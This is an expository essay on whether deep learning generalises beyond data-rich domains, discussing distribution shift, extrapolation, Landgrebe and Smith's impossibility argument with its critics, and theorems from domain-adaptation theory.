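# Does deep learning generalise beyond narrow, data-rich domains?

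## What the question means

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and protein-structure predictors use it. Hardly anyone doubts that the method works where examples are plentiful and the task is well defined, but people disagree about how well it works elsewhere. Sceptics hold that a function fitted to examples works well only on cases similar to those examples. Their opponents point to large models, trained on very varied data, that do things nobody trained them to do. The philosopher David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), complains that the two camps largely talk past each other. One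 reason is that "generalise" has several meanings.

### Fitting a function to examples

The basic case is supervised learning. Someone collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs (a photograph and its label, a molecule and its measured energy), and an algorithm looks for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Statisticians use "regression" for predicting a number, but here it covers any procedure that chooses a function for its low average error on examples, whether the outputs are numbers, labels or words.

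Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the standard formulas. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of a single prediction: for labels it can be 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and for numbers it is often the squared error. The true risk of f is its expected loss over the probability distribution P that produces the cases:

R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

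Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows P. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n examples in hand:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)).

Training searches for a function f with low empirical risk, with the aim that its true risk will be low too. A function "generalises well" in this sense if the two risks are close, even if both are high. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 40% of its training examples and 40% of new ones generalises perfectly.

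Both formulas refer to the same P. The framework assumes that the examples are independent draws from P and that P does not change. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery as a case where the assumption fails. Tests are expensive, so chemists choose which compounds to test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample. The distribution that the training examples come from is called the training distribution. If a system is used on cases from another distribution Q, a low risk under P does not by itself guarantee anything about its errors on those cases.

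Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks of 64 units to compute x² from examples with x between −3 and 3. The networks fit x² almost exactly in that range, but their output outside it depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that each unit applies. A network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, computes a chain of straight segments and continues in a straight line past the last bend. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network follows roughly 6x − 9 from there. That line gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the correct value is 900. GELU, a smoother activation used in many language models, does no better far outside the training range. At x = 200, the trained network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

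More examples from the same range do not fix this. In a variant with only twelve units, going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the range about eightfold. The extra points showed where the bends should go, but they carry no information about what lies past 3.

Yet networks do not always fail outside the range of their training data. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x| extrapolates with essentially no error, because |x| is two straight lines and the data include the corner where they meet. Rocha and colleagues infer from this that the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and that the data must be sufficient to determine that function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of the teeth gets the other forty-seven wrong.

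### How language models get their training

Developers first pretrain a large language model by splitting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss over trillions of steps. This is again empirical risk, with labels taken from the text itself. But this single task includes many others, because predicting the next token of a chess record, a French translation or a worked proof takes different knowledge, and all of these predictions count towards the same average.

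In post-training, which comes next, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of material. They first use written examples of good answers, then tasks where the model receives a reward for each of its own attempts. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The aim is now a high expected reward over the model's own outputs. This makes "the training data" harder to define, since much of what shapes the final system is text it generated itself, on tasks that developers picked.

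In-context learning happens when a trained model is in use and its parameters no longer change. A user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, say four sentences rewritten under some made-up rule, and the model applies the rule to a fifth. The same fixed network can thus behave as many different functions, depending on what precedes the question. This can be described as learning a new task or, using the formulas above, as evaluating one function from text to next token on a prompt that may or may not resemble the training text. Much of the disagreement over generalisation arises because people start from different descriptions.

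### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use. Shifts are usually classified by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of training on posts from one social media platform and testing on another. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, the same article can count as local news for one newspaper and world news for another, so a classifier built for the first newspaper will mislabel articles at the second, even if they resemble its training data.

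Shifts also differ in whether the new inputs fall within the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs it gives more than zero probability. A shift within the support makes some familiar cases more common, while a shift outside it introduces cases that could never have appeared in the training data.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) tested a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into three parts. First, Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. Second, people with the same characteristics may have different chances of employment in the two states. Third, Maryland may have kinds of people who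 were rare or absent in the West Virginia data. Reweighting the old data can help with the first part, the second may call for new labels or new variables, and the third calls for data about the people who were missing or rare.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined outside the support of the training distribution. It compares the old input-output relation with the new one, and where the training distribution has no weight, the old relation could be anything. A model's behaviour on such inputs therefore depends on assumptions built into its design or training method, as with the ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) observes that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training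 data.

The exact edge of the support is of little use for text and photographs, since almost any sentence has some tiny probability. A more practical approach is to call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never, and to use "coverage" for how much of a model's input in use is represented in its training data, and how densely. Calling an input OOD still requires saying in what respect it is new. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which they withheld a whole group of materials, such as every compound containing a given chemical element, and used models to predict properties of that group. Most of the tests were easy, and in the models' internal representations the withheld groups mostly sat in regions that other training data covered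 well.

### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test

A simplified version of the dispute is whether neural networks can extrapolate beyond their training examples or only interpolate between them. The distinction is clear with a single input, as in the x² fit. With many inputs, the standard definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

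Balestriero, Pesentі and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that almost everything is extrapolation on this definition. A new point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the old ones along any single direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples N has to exceed about 2^(d/2)/d before a new point is likely to land inside. At d = 100 that is roughly eleven trillion examples, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. They found the same with real images. Using ten randomly chosen features from a trained image network, 90% of ImageNet test images lay within the hull of the training images, but this fell to 26% with twenty features and 1% with thirty. Image classifiers still do well on such test images, so lying outside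 the hull can't be what makes a case hard.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the final decision takes place, most test points lay inside the convex hull of the training data. But he too found the hull to be the wrong criterion, because closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also suggests that closeness matters. Test photographs fall outside the hull of the training photographs, but much nearer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels do.

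A network can also fail on inputs that lie between its training examples. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It handled other even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones, although 7 lies between 6 and 8. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so for a network that receives binary digits, the last input never varied in training. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, proposes the term "hyperpolation" for moving in a direction along which the training data never varied. Distance from the training data and the directions in which those data varied are therefore more informative than the labels "interpolation" and "extrapolation".

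### Many tasks or unfamiliar ones

The AI researcher François Chollet offered a different scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). At the bottom are programs with no generalisation, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a fixed set of tasks, given examples that cover the distribution densely. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples of it were humans and possibly other intelligent species. He thought that machine learning had so far been about local generalisation, and that arguably no AI system of 2019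 had reached broad generalisation.

He also asked to whom a situation is new. A situation can be new to the system but familiar to its developers, who may have built in the answer or gathered data with that test in mind.

The ladder is useful, but each step up adds both breadth and novelty, which can vary independently. Breadth is the number and variety of things that one system does, and novelty is how far a case lies from the system's training. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in unseen photographs like those it trained on has neither. A language model that does well on GLUE, a set of varied language tests, has breadth, but developers know the tasks in advance and can train for them, so the score is little evidence that it can handle novel cases. A model that predicts the energy of compounds of an element missing from its training data has novelty, at least in its chemistry, but does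 only one narrow task. A household robot that makes coffee in a randomly chosen kitchen needs both, because it must find, recognise and operate several objects in a room that nobody prepared it for.

Many arguments confuse breadth with the ability to handle novel tasks. A system that does well on a long list of tasks has breadth, but some or all of those tasks may have been in its training data. Failing one strange puzzle is evidence that a system handles novelty poorly, but the system may still do well across many domains.

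### Three versions of the sceptical claim

The strongest negative answer is that no function fitted to examples can amount to general ability, however large it is and however much data it is fitted to. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith are the best-known defenders of this view. Rocha and colleagues hold a related view, that a model is right outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data, and that scale alone will not produce this structure. A claim of impossibility needs an argument or proof, because the failures of existing systems can always be attributed to too little data or poor design. One clear case of general ability in a trained network would disprove the claim.

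The coverage version is more moderate. It holds that a system can perform well across a very broad range of tasks, but only as far as its training covers them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a contest built from unfamiliar puzzles, describes the reasoning of the leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", but grants that they can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. The claim becomes circular if every success is taken as proof that the data covered the case, because then no result could count against it. Testing it requires a measure of coverage that does not depend on the model's score.

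The rare-case version is the mildest criticism. On this view, average performance is good, perhaps excellent, but systems fail on rare cases too often for demanding uses. An edge case is a situation that seldom arises but still has to be handled correctly. The long tail is all such situations taken together, which make up a sizeable share of the total even though each is rare. Average accuracy can hide these failures. If one case in a thousand is of an unusual kind and the system gets every one of those wrong, its accuracy can still be 99.9%. That is good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a program that decides a thousand times an hour whether the road ahead is clear, because it would be wrong about once an hour.

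## The argument that regression cannot produce general ability

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued for the impossibility claim since 2019. *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a symposium on their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, notes that the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They restated their case in October 2026 and again concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. They define AGI as a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the human world.

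### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that neural networks are regression models. Training produces equations that relate inputs to outputs, and Landgrebe and Smith, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), call these "nothing but a special case of regression models". This is true in the broad sense of "regression", even for chatbots. But it only describes how training picks the parameters. It implies little about what the trained function can compute, since fitting can also produce a function that adds numbers or sorts a list. The premise supports the argument only when combined with a claim about what fitting requires.

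Landgrebe and Smith make that claim in *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019). They argue that developers need many digital input-output pairs, that similar inputs must lead to similar outputs, and that the pairs must represent as much as possible of the variation the system will meet in use. Spam filtering meets these conditions because people sort their email fairly consistently and developers can collect millions of examples. Predicting the oil price does not, because political and economic events bear no consistent relation to it. The relation between inputs and outputs also has to stay the same over time. Once the inputs stop matching the training distribution, they write, the model fails without warning. In one of their examples, from January 2019, Google Translate turned a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run into one about ordering flour to run. *Mehl* is German for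 flour, and the training text had too few sentences that used a surname alone in this military way.

The next premise is about systems in the world, which Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, divide into two kinds. A "logic system", such as a working steam engine, has a fixed set of variables, behaves the same way wherever it is, and is ergodic (defined below). A "complex system" has variables that change, behaves differently depending on context, and is non-ergodic. Its variables change when, for example, a child learns to swim and can now do things that earlier descriptions of the child had no variables for. People, the weather, conversations and city traffic are all complex systems.

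They conclude from this that no sample of human behaviour, or of an open environment, is ever representative, because there is no stable distribution to draw it from. They argue that machine learning can therefore succeed only in closed or regular settings, such as the game of Go, missile defence or a train on its own track. Central San Francisco is not such a setting for a car, because at any moment a flock of birds may fly low across the road while a child runs out after a ball. They expect many useful narrow systems, but no machine even as intelligent as an ant.

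### Ergodicity and the gamble

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put ergodicity at the centre of the argument. The standard definition starts with a set of possible states, a rule T that moves the system from one state to the next, and a probability measure that T leaves unchanged. A set of states is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, so that there are no separate regions in which a history could get stuck. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows for any quantity f with a finite average:

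lim (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], summing over k from 0 to n − 1 as n grows.

The left side is the average over time along a single history that starts at x, and the right side is the average over all possible states. In an ergodic system, watching one history for long enough gives the average over all states. A process is non-ergodic with respect to some quantity if the time average doesn't converge, or if it converges to a different value.

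Their example is a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps playing gets about as many good rounds as bad ones, and each pair of one good and one bad round multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with £100, the median player has 52 pence after 100 rounds, while the expected wealth is about £13,000 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

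The gamble shows that two averages can differ, but it is an odd example of something that cannot be learned. A learner that watched one player for a few hundred rounds would see the two multipliers come up about equally often. From that it could work out the growth of the average, the typical player's decline and the odds of any given fortune. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the multipliers that produce it follow a fixed, simple distribution. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, but that means it does not support the premise either.

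A deeper problem is that they write as if non-ergodicity means that the distribution in use will differ from the training distribution, and it doesn't. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and someone draws one and flips it forever. This process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was drawn. Yet anyone who has seen the first thousand flips can predict the rest about as well as possible. Conversely, a regular cycle of four seasons is ergodic by the definition above, but a model trained only on summer days may still be useless in winter. The argument requires that the world keep producing cases unlike the training data, and the claim about changing variables comes closer to this than the claim about non-ergodicity does.

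### From "no guarantee" to "no success"

If the world does keep producing such cases, a low error on the training data "provides no guarantee as to future performance", as Landgrebe and Smith point out. This is correct and follows from the formulas for risk. But they also say that adequate sampling is impossible, and conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. That far stronger claim does not follow from the lack of a guarantee. For example, a network fitted to |x| extrapolates almost perfectly, even though it has no general guarantee outside its training range.

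Getting from one claim to the other requires a reason to think that new situations have too little in common with old ones, but they often have a lot in common. The birds, the child and the ball may never have appeared together in a car's training data, but each of them surely has. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, because this can't be worked out from the definition of a complex system.

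Another supposed impossibility proof has a similar gap. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a paper whose abstract claims to show that learning cannot produce AGI in any feasible amount of computation. The paper's introduction is about the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but its proof covers an arbitrary distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A task can be hopeless for some distributions in so wide a class and manageable for the one that people actually live in. (The no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible problems, raise the same difficulty.)

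The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a model may fail on a valid case missing from its training sample. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) makes this point about any model built from a representative sample, meaning one from which future cases are unlikely to deviate much. Landgrebe and Smith's own 2021 wording is in places closer to this conclusion than to a claim of impossibility. They write that trained models cannot cope with cases that are absent from the training data or rare in it, and that the problem becomes more apparent as the scope grows. These claims are testable and concern matters of degree.

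### People learn from one history too

If the lack of a representative sample ruled out general ability, it should do so for people too. A person also learns from a single finite stretch of experience in the same changing world, and cannot sample the future. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But if they are right, a physical system can succeed without a representative sample, so the lack of one cannot alone rule out general ability in machines.

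They could say that people do not start from nothing. Their 2019 work cites experiments in which infants sort the world into solid, lasting objects before they learn grammar, and they call it naive to think that learning could happen without such built-in structure. This is a serious point about how much knowledge a learner must begin with. But evolution shaped that structure in past environments as complex as the present one, and engineers can also build structure into a network or pretrain it. In one 2019 paper they even allow that some other entity, given real intentions and the ability to modify itself, could evolve to hold convincing conversations.

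Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, asks in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, published in 2023, whether individuals really "cope" with hurricanes or stock market crashes. People don't cope if coping takes an accurate model of the whole system, but if their rough and often mistaken approximations are good enough, a machine's might be too. The computer scientist William Rapaport makes much the same point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that any model leaves things out, and that a creature that tried to take everything in would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport would compare the cars' serious accidents with those of human drivers, who have no such proof.

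### Whether a machine must model a brain

The book also relies on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. It argues that this system is too complex for anyone to model well enough to do this.

Rapaport answers that copying a process and matching its results are different goals. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from building a new example of its type. Forecasters cannot say to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An AGI would need to have human-level intelligence, but it would not have to duplicate any particular person.

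Rapaport and Simon also doubt that complex systems are impossible to model mathematically. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith slide from claiming that no known mathematics can model them to claiming that none could. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, but they offer no such proof. Simon points to NASA's asteroid missions, which succeeded although nobody can exactly solve the equations for several gravitating bodies. Landgrebe and Smith count the solar system as a logic system, however, which weakens the example. The weather is a better example, because they list it as complex and forecasts for the next few days are still useful. Simon adds that networks themselves look complex during training, since their parameters keep changing and the process can get stuck in one region.

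Landgrebe and Smith answer two opposing arguments. One relies on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere in the region. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function, a large enough network can approximate it. They reply that the theorem proves such a network exists but not that training will find it, that it covers only a bounded region, and that it assumes a fixed function. All three points are right, and the network fitted to x² illustrates the second, because it failed outside its training range.

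The other argument rests on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer (a quantum one, in his version) could simulate any finite physical system perfectly. A brain is such a system, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could ever measure. This is a convincing objection to simulation as a practical route to AGI. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce a single history and could not predict an open environment. But a real brain can't predict one either, and if the simulated person could do what the original could, the machine would have general ability.

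So neither argument shows that training will produce general ability. But Landgrebe and Smith need to show that it cannot, and refuting two arguments for the opposite view doesn't show that.

### The prediction about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith's most testable claim, made in 2021, is that machine learning cannot teach machines to hold real conversations. They predicted that a trained model might get through one exchange but would soon break down in another, in a way that showed it could not meet basic human expectations at all. They noted that chatbots at the time still struggled to book a room or a flight without extra effort from the customer.

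*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* makes the case at greater length. It argues that human dialogue varies without limit, so there could never be enough training data, and that much of what people mean stays unsaid. It also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by earning rewards, could not help, because a conversation has no score. The evidence available at the time supported this argument. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had answered 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly.

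Current chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject, keep track of what was said earlier and work out what a vague remark refers to. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, using a model of human preferences to supply the missing score. In 2022 the book still called it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network whose replies would fit the whole of any conversation. A year later Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably gives such replies, though he denied that it understands them. A 2023 review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten judged that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning.

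In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith set a demanding standard, asking for a machine that talks aloud, sees the other person, takes the initiative as people do, and never makes its partner adjust to talking with a machine. Chatbots with voice and camera input meet part of this standard, but they mostly wait for someone to address them, and they sometimes fail in ways a person would not. If one strange failure in some future conversation is enough to vindicate the 2021 prediction, almost nothing could refute it. The prediction was wrong about whether machine learning could produce systems that people can talk to.

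The 2026 paper treats language models as partial models, of "mostly correct syntax" for instance, and attributes much of their benchmark success to contamination, meaning that test material leaked into the training data. It also makes the new prediction that tests with fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because almost any prompt of a few dozen words is a sequence that nobody has written before. The prediction is presumably about a deeper kind of novelty, but testing it would require a way to measure that novelty without looking at whether the model succeeds.

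### Marcus on data and transfer

Scepticism about deep learning doesn't require a theory of complex systems. Gary Marcus, whose experiment with even numbers came up earlier, listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning* (2018) and qualified several with "thus far". The first was the need for data. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a definition that lets a reader tell at once whether a friend has one. Deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

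His other main complaint was that deep learning transferred poorly to new situations. DeepMind had trained networks to play Atari games, and in a video of Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, one network was credited with realising that it should dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then tested a later DeepMind method on slightly altered versions of the game. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or added a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such systems had no concept of a wall and had learned what to do only in a narrow set of scenes. He also cited Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted irrelevant sentences into passages that networks had to answer questions about. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

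The best reply is that these systems had narrow training. The Breakout player learned one game from scratch, so nothing in its training showed that paddle height could vary. Large language models start from very broad pretraining, and they can now use a made-up word after reading one definition, though a fair test needs a newly invented word because "schmister" has been online for years. This answers the claim about definitions but not the point about data, because pretraining uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Models now need fewer examples for each new task, at least for tasks that pretraining has prepared them for. The transfer complaint leaves open how far that preparation reaches, and Marcus's evidence from 2017 can't settle it for today's models.

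### Pearl on observation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, raised an objection that would hold even with unlimited data and an unchanging world. He describes a ladder with three levels: seeing which things occur together, knowing what would happen if we intervened, and knowing what would have happened if things had gone differently. Fitting a function to observations reaches only the first level.

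Suppose hospital records show that half of all patients take a certain drug, that 80% of those who take it recover, and that 20% of the others do. Here are two worlds that would produce these records:

- The drug works. It raises a patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 80%, and who takes it is a matter of chance.
- The drug does nothing. Half the cases are mild and always recover, the other half are severe and never do, and 80% of mild cases take the drug against 20% of severe ones.

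If doctors gave everyone the drug, 80% would recover in the first world and 50% in the second. A network trained only on who took the drug and who recovered would learn the same function in both, and more such records would not help. Telling the worlds apart requires an experiment, data on how severe the cases were, or knowledge from elsewhere.

Pearl himself gave the best reply to applying this argument to language models. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), he said that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore", because the data are now text, and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. For example, a model's training text can include the report of a drug trial. The blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes him from the same interview as saying that he had to reconsider his proof. The mathematics still holds for a table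 of bare observations, but language models don't learn from such a table. Neither do systems that learn by trial and error, because their data include the effects of their own actions.

Zečević and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Causal Parrots* that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts from its training text. Their tests of the models then available supported that view. If they are right, a model should do well on drugs that people have written about and badly on a new mechanism that it has to reason out from a description. This dispute, too, is therefore about whether the training data covers the case, and an experimenter can examine it by making up mechanisms that no text describes.

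### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report it published in March 2025. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a much weaker claim than Landgrebe and Smith's, because someone who expects neural networks to produce AGI with a better training method would also have answered "unlikely". The answers also predate the models of 2026.

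## What the theorems establish

Landgrebe and Smith are right that low training error alone guarantees nothing about cases from another distribution. Learning theory has more exact results, some describing situations in which no learner can be sure of success and others giving conditions under which a learner must succeed. For each result, it is hard to tell whether real tasks meet its assumptions.

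### Counting every possible labelling

The no-free-lunch theorems are the most sweeping negative results. For example, if a domain has only four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each is labelled 0 or 1, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. If a learner sees that 00 and 01 are both labelled 0, four of these labellings remain possible, and they give 10 and 11 the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A learner that predicts (0, 0) gets two, one, one and none right, an average of 50%. Every other prediction has the same average, whatever the training labels were.

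David Wolpert proved the general version of the no free lunch theorem in 1996. As stated by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two labels, so by this measure a deep network does no better than random guessing.

The result depends on giving all sixteen labellings equal weight. Suppose all four inputs share a label half the time, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the other fourteen labellings split the remaining half evenly. All zeros is then seven times as likely as each of the other three labellings that fit the data, and the prediction (0, 0) gets 80% of the unseen labels right on average. Treating all labellings as equally likely assumes that the cases already seen carry no information about the rest. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that learning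 from examples fails where seen cases do carry information about unseen ones.

Other no-free-lunch results need no such weighting, as the philosopher Gordon Belot points out in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020). Hilary Putnam showed that any program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence will get every digit wrong on some sequence, namely the one in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. That sequence is computable, since running the program generates it. A second program could learn everything the first one can and this sequence too, so there is no best program. Belot also shows that any method of prediction, computable or not, eventually gets every digit right for only a countable set of infinite sequences, and fails on an uncountable set. This limit also applies to whatever method people use. It rules out a learner that succeeds at everything, which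 is a much higher standard than general ability in the human sense.

### A bound on error under new conditions

More useful theorems compare two particular distributions. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. The best-known result comes from Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to any classifier h with two possible labels from a class H of candidates, such as all networks of a given design:

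R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(h) is the classifier's error rate under the training distribution. The divergence d(P, Q) measures the differences between the two distributions that classifiers in H can detect. It is twice the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P + R_Q that a single classifier in H can reach, so it is large if no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

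To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Where h is wrong under Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under P by at most ½ d(P, Q). Under P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

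*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a spam filter that was trained on someone's work email and now has to sort their private email. If the filter is wrong on 2% of work messages, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 1%, it will be wrong on at most 8% of private messages. The user can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell the two mailboxes apart and measuring how well it does. Estimating λ usually requires some labelled private messages.

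A richer class H makes the two mailboxes easier to tell apart, which raises the divergence. For a large network, half the divergence can be close to 1, and the bound then permits any error rate. The bound is therefore a poor guide to modern systems, and a large value is no reason to expect failure.

### The same rule can still give wrong answers

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that every term of the bound is necessary, even under covariate shift, where the correct label for each input stays the same. The result is for learners that have labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q.

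One of their examples can be described as a street where every even-numbered house has a garage and no odd-numbered house does. A learner sees only the house number, and can only learn rules of the form "a garage up to number n, none after that". It trains on the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999 and is tested on the even numbers from 2 to 2,000. The labels never conflict, since no house is in both sets. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the street has about as many even houses as odd ones. Yet the learner concludes that no house has a garage, and gets every even house wrong. The missing condition is a small λ, because no cut-off suits both sides of the street. A learner that could tell odd from even would have the same trouble, because "no house has a garage" would still fit its training data.

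A small λ is not enough either. Suppose the learner trains on houses 1 to 1,000, which all have garages, and has to predict which of houses 1,001 to 2,000 have them. The garages could stop after house 1,000 or after house 2,000, and both rules fit the training data perfectly. Whatever the learner predicts for the later houses, it will be wrong about at least half of them under one of these rules.

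The general theorems likewise establish that if either a small divergence or a small λ is missing, then for any learning algorithm and any number of examples, there are problems on which the algorithm's error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. Ben-David and colleagues add that covariate shift is a weak assumption when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, because the same input then rarely appears in both samples and almost any labels are consistent with the assumption. They also show that there are pairs of tasks with identical training data where reweighting that data to resemble the new inputs greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other.

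These are worst cases, and all of them assume no labels from the new distribution. A single labelled house from the even side would have exposed the mistake. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* finds guarantees unachievable "without strong prior knowledge" about the task, unless the samples are prohibitively large. Whether a network has anything like such knowledge depends on its design and earlier training.

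### Straight lines outside the data

Theory describes fairly precisely the assumptions built into one kind of network, the ReLU network. Such a network continues in a straight line past its last bend, as the one fitted to x² did, but this alone doesn't determine how far out the last bend lies. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that along any direction from the origin, the output approaches a straight line, and the difference in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an idealised two-layer network with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight as soon as the inputs left the training range.

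Suppose a town's temperature follows 10 − 8cos(2πt) degrees Celsius, where t is the time in years, and a network learns it from data that end on 1 April of the fourth year. At that moment the temperature is 10 °C and rising at about 50 degrees a year. If the network continues at that slope, it will predict 35 °C for 1 October and 60 °C for the next 1 April, but the correct temperature on both dates is 10 °C.

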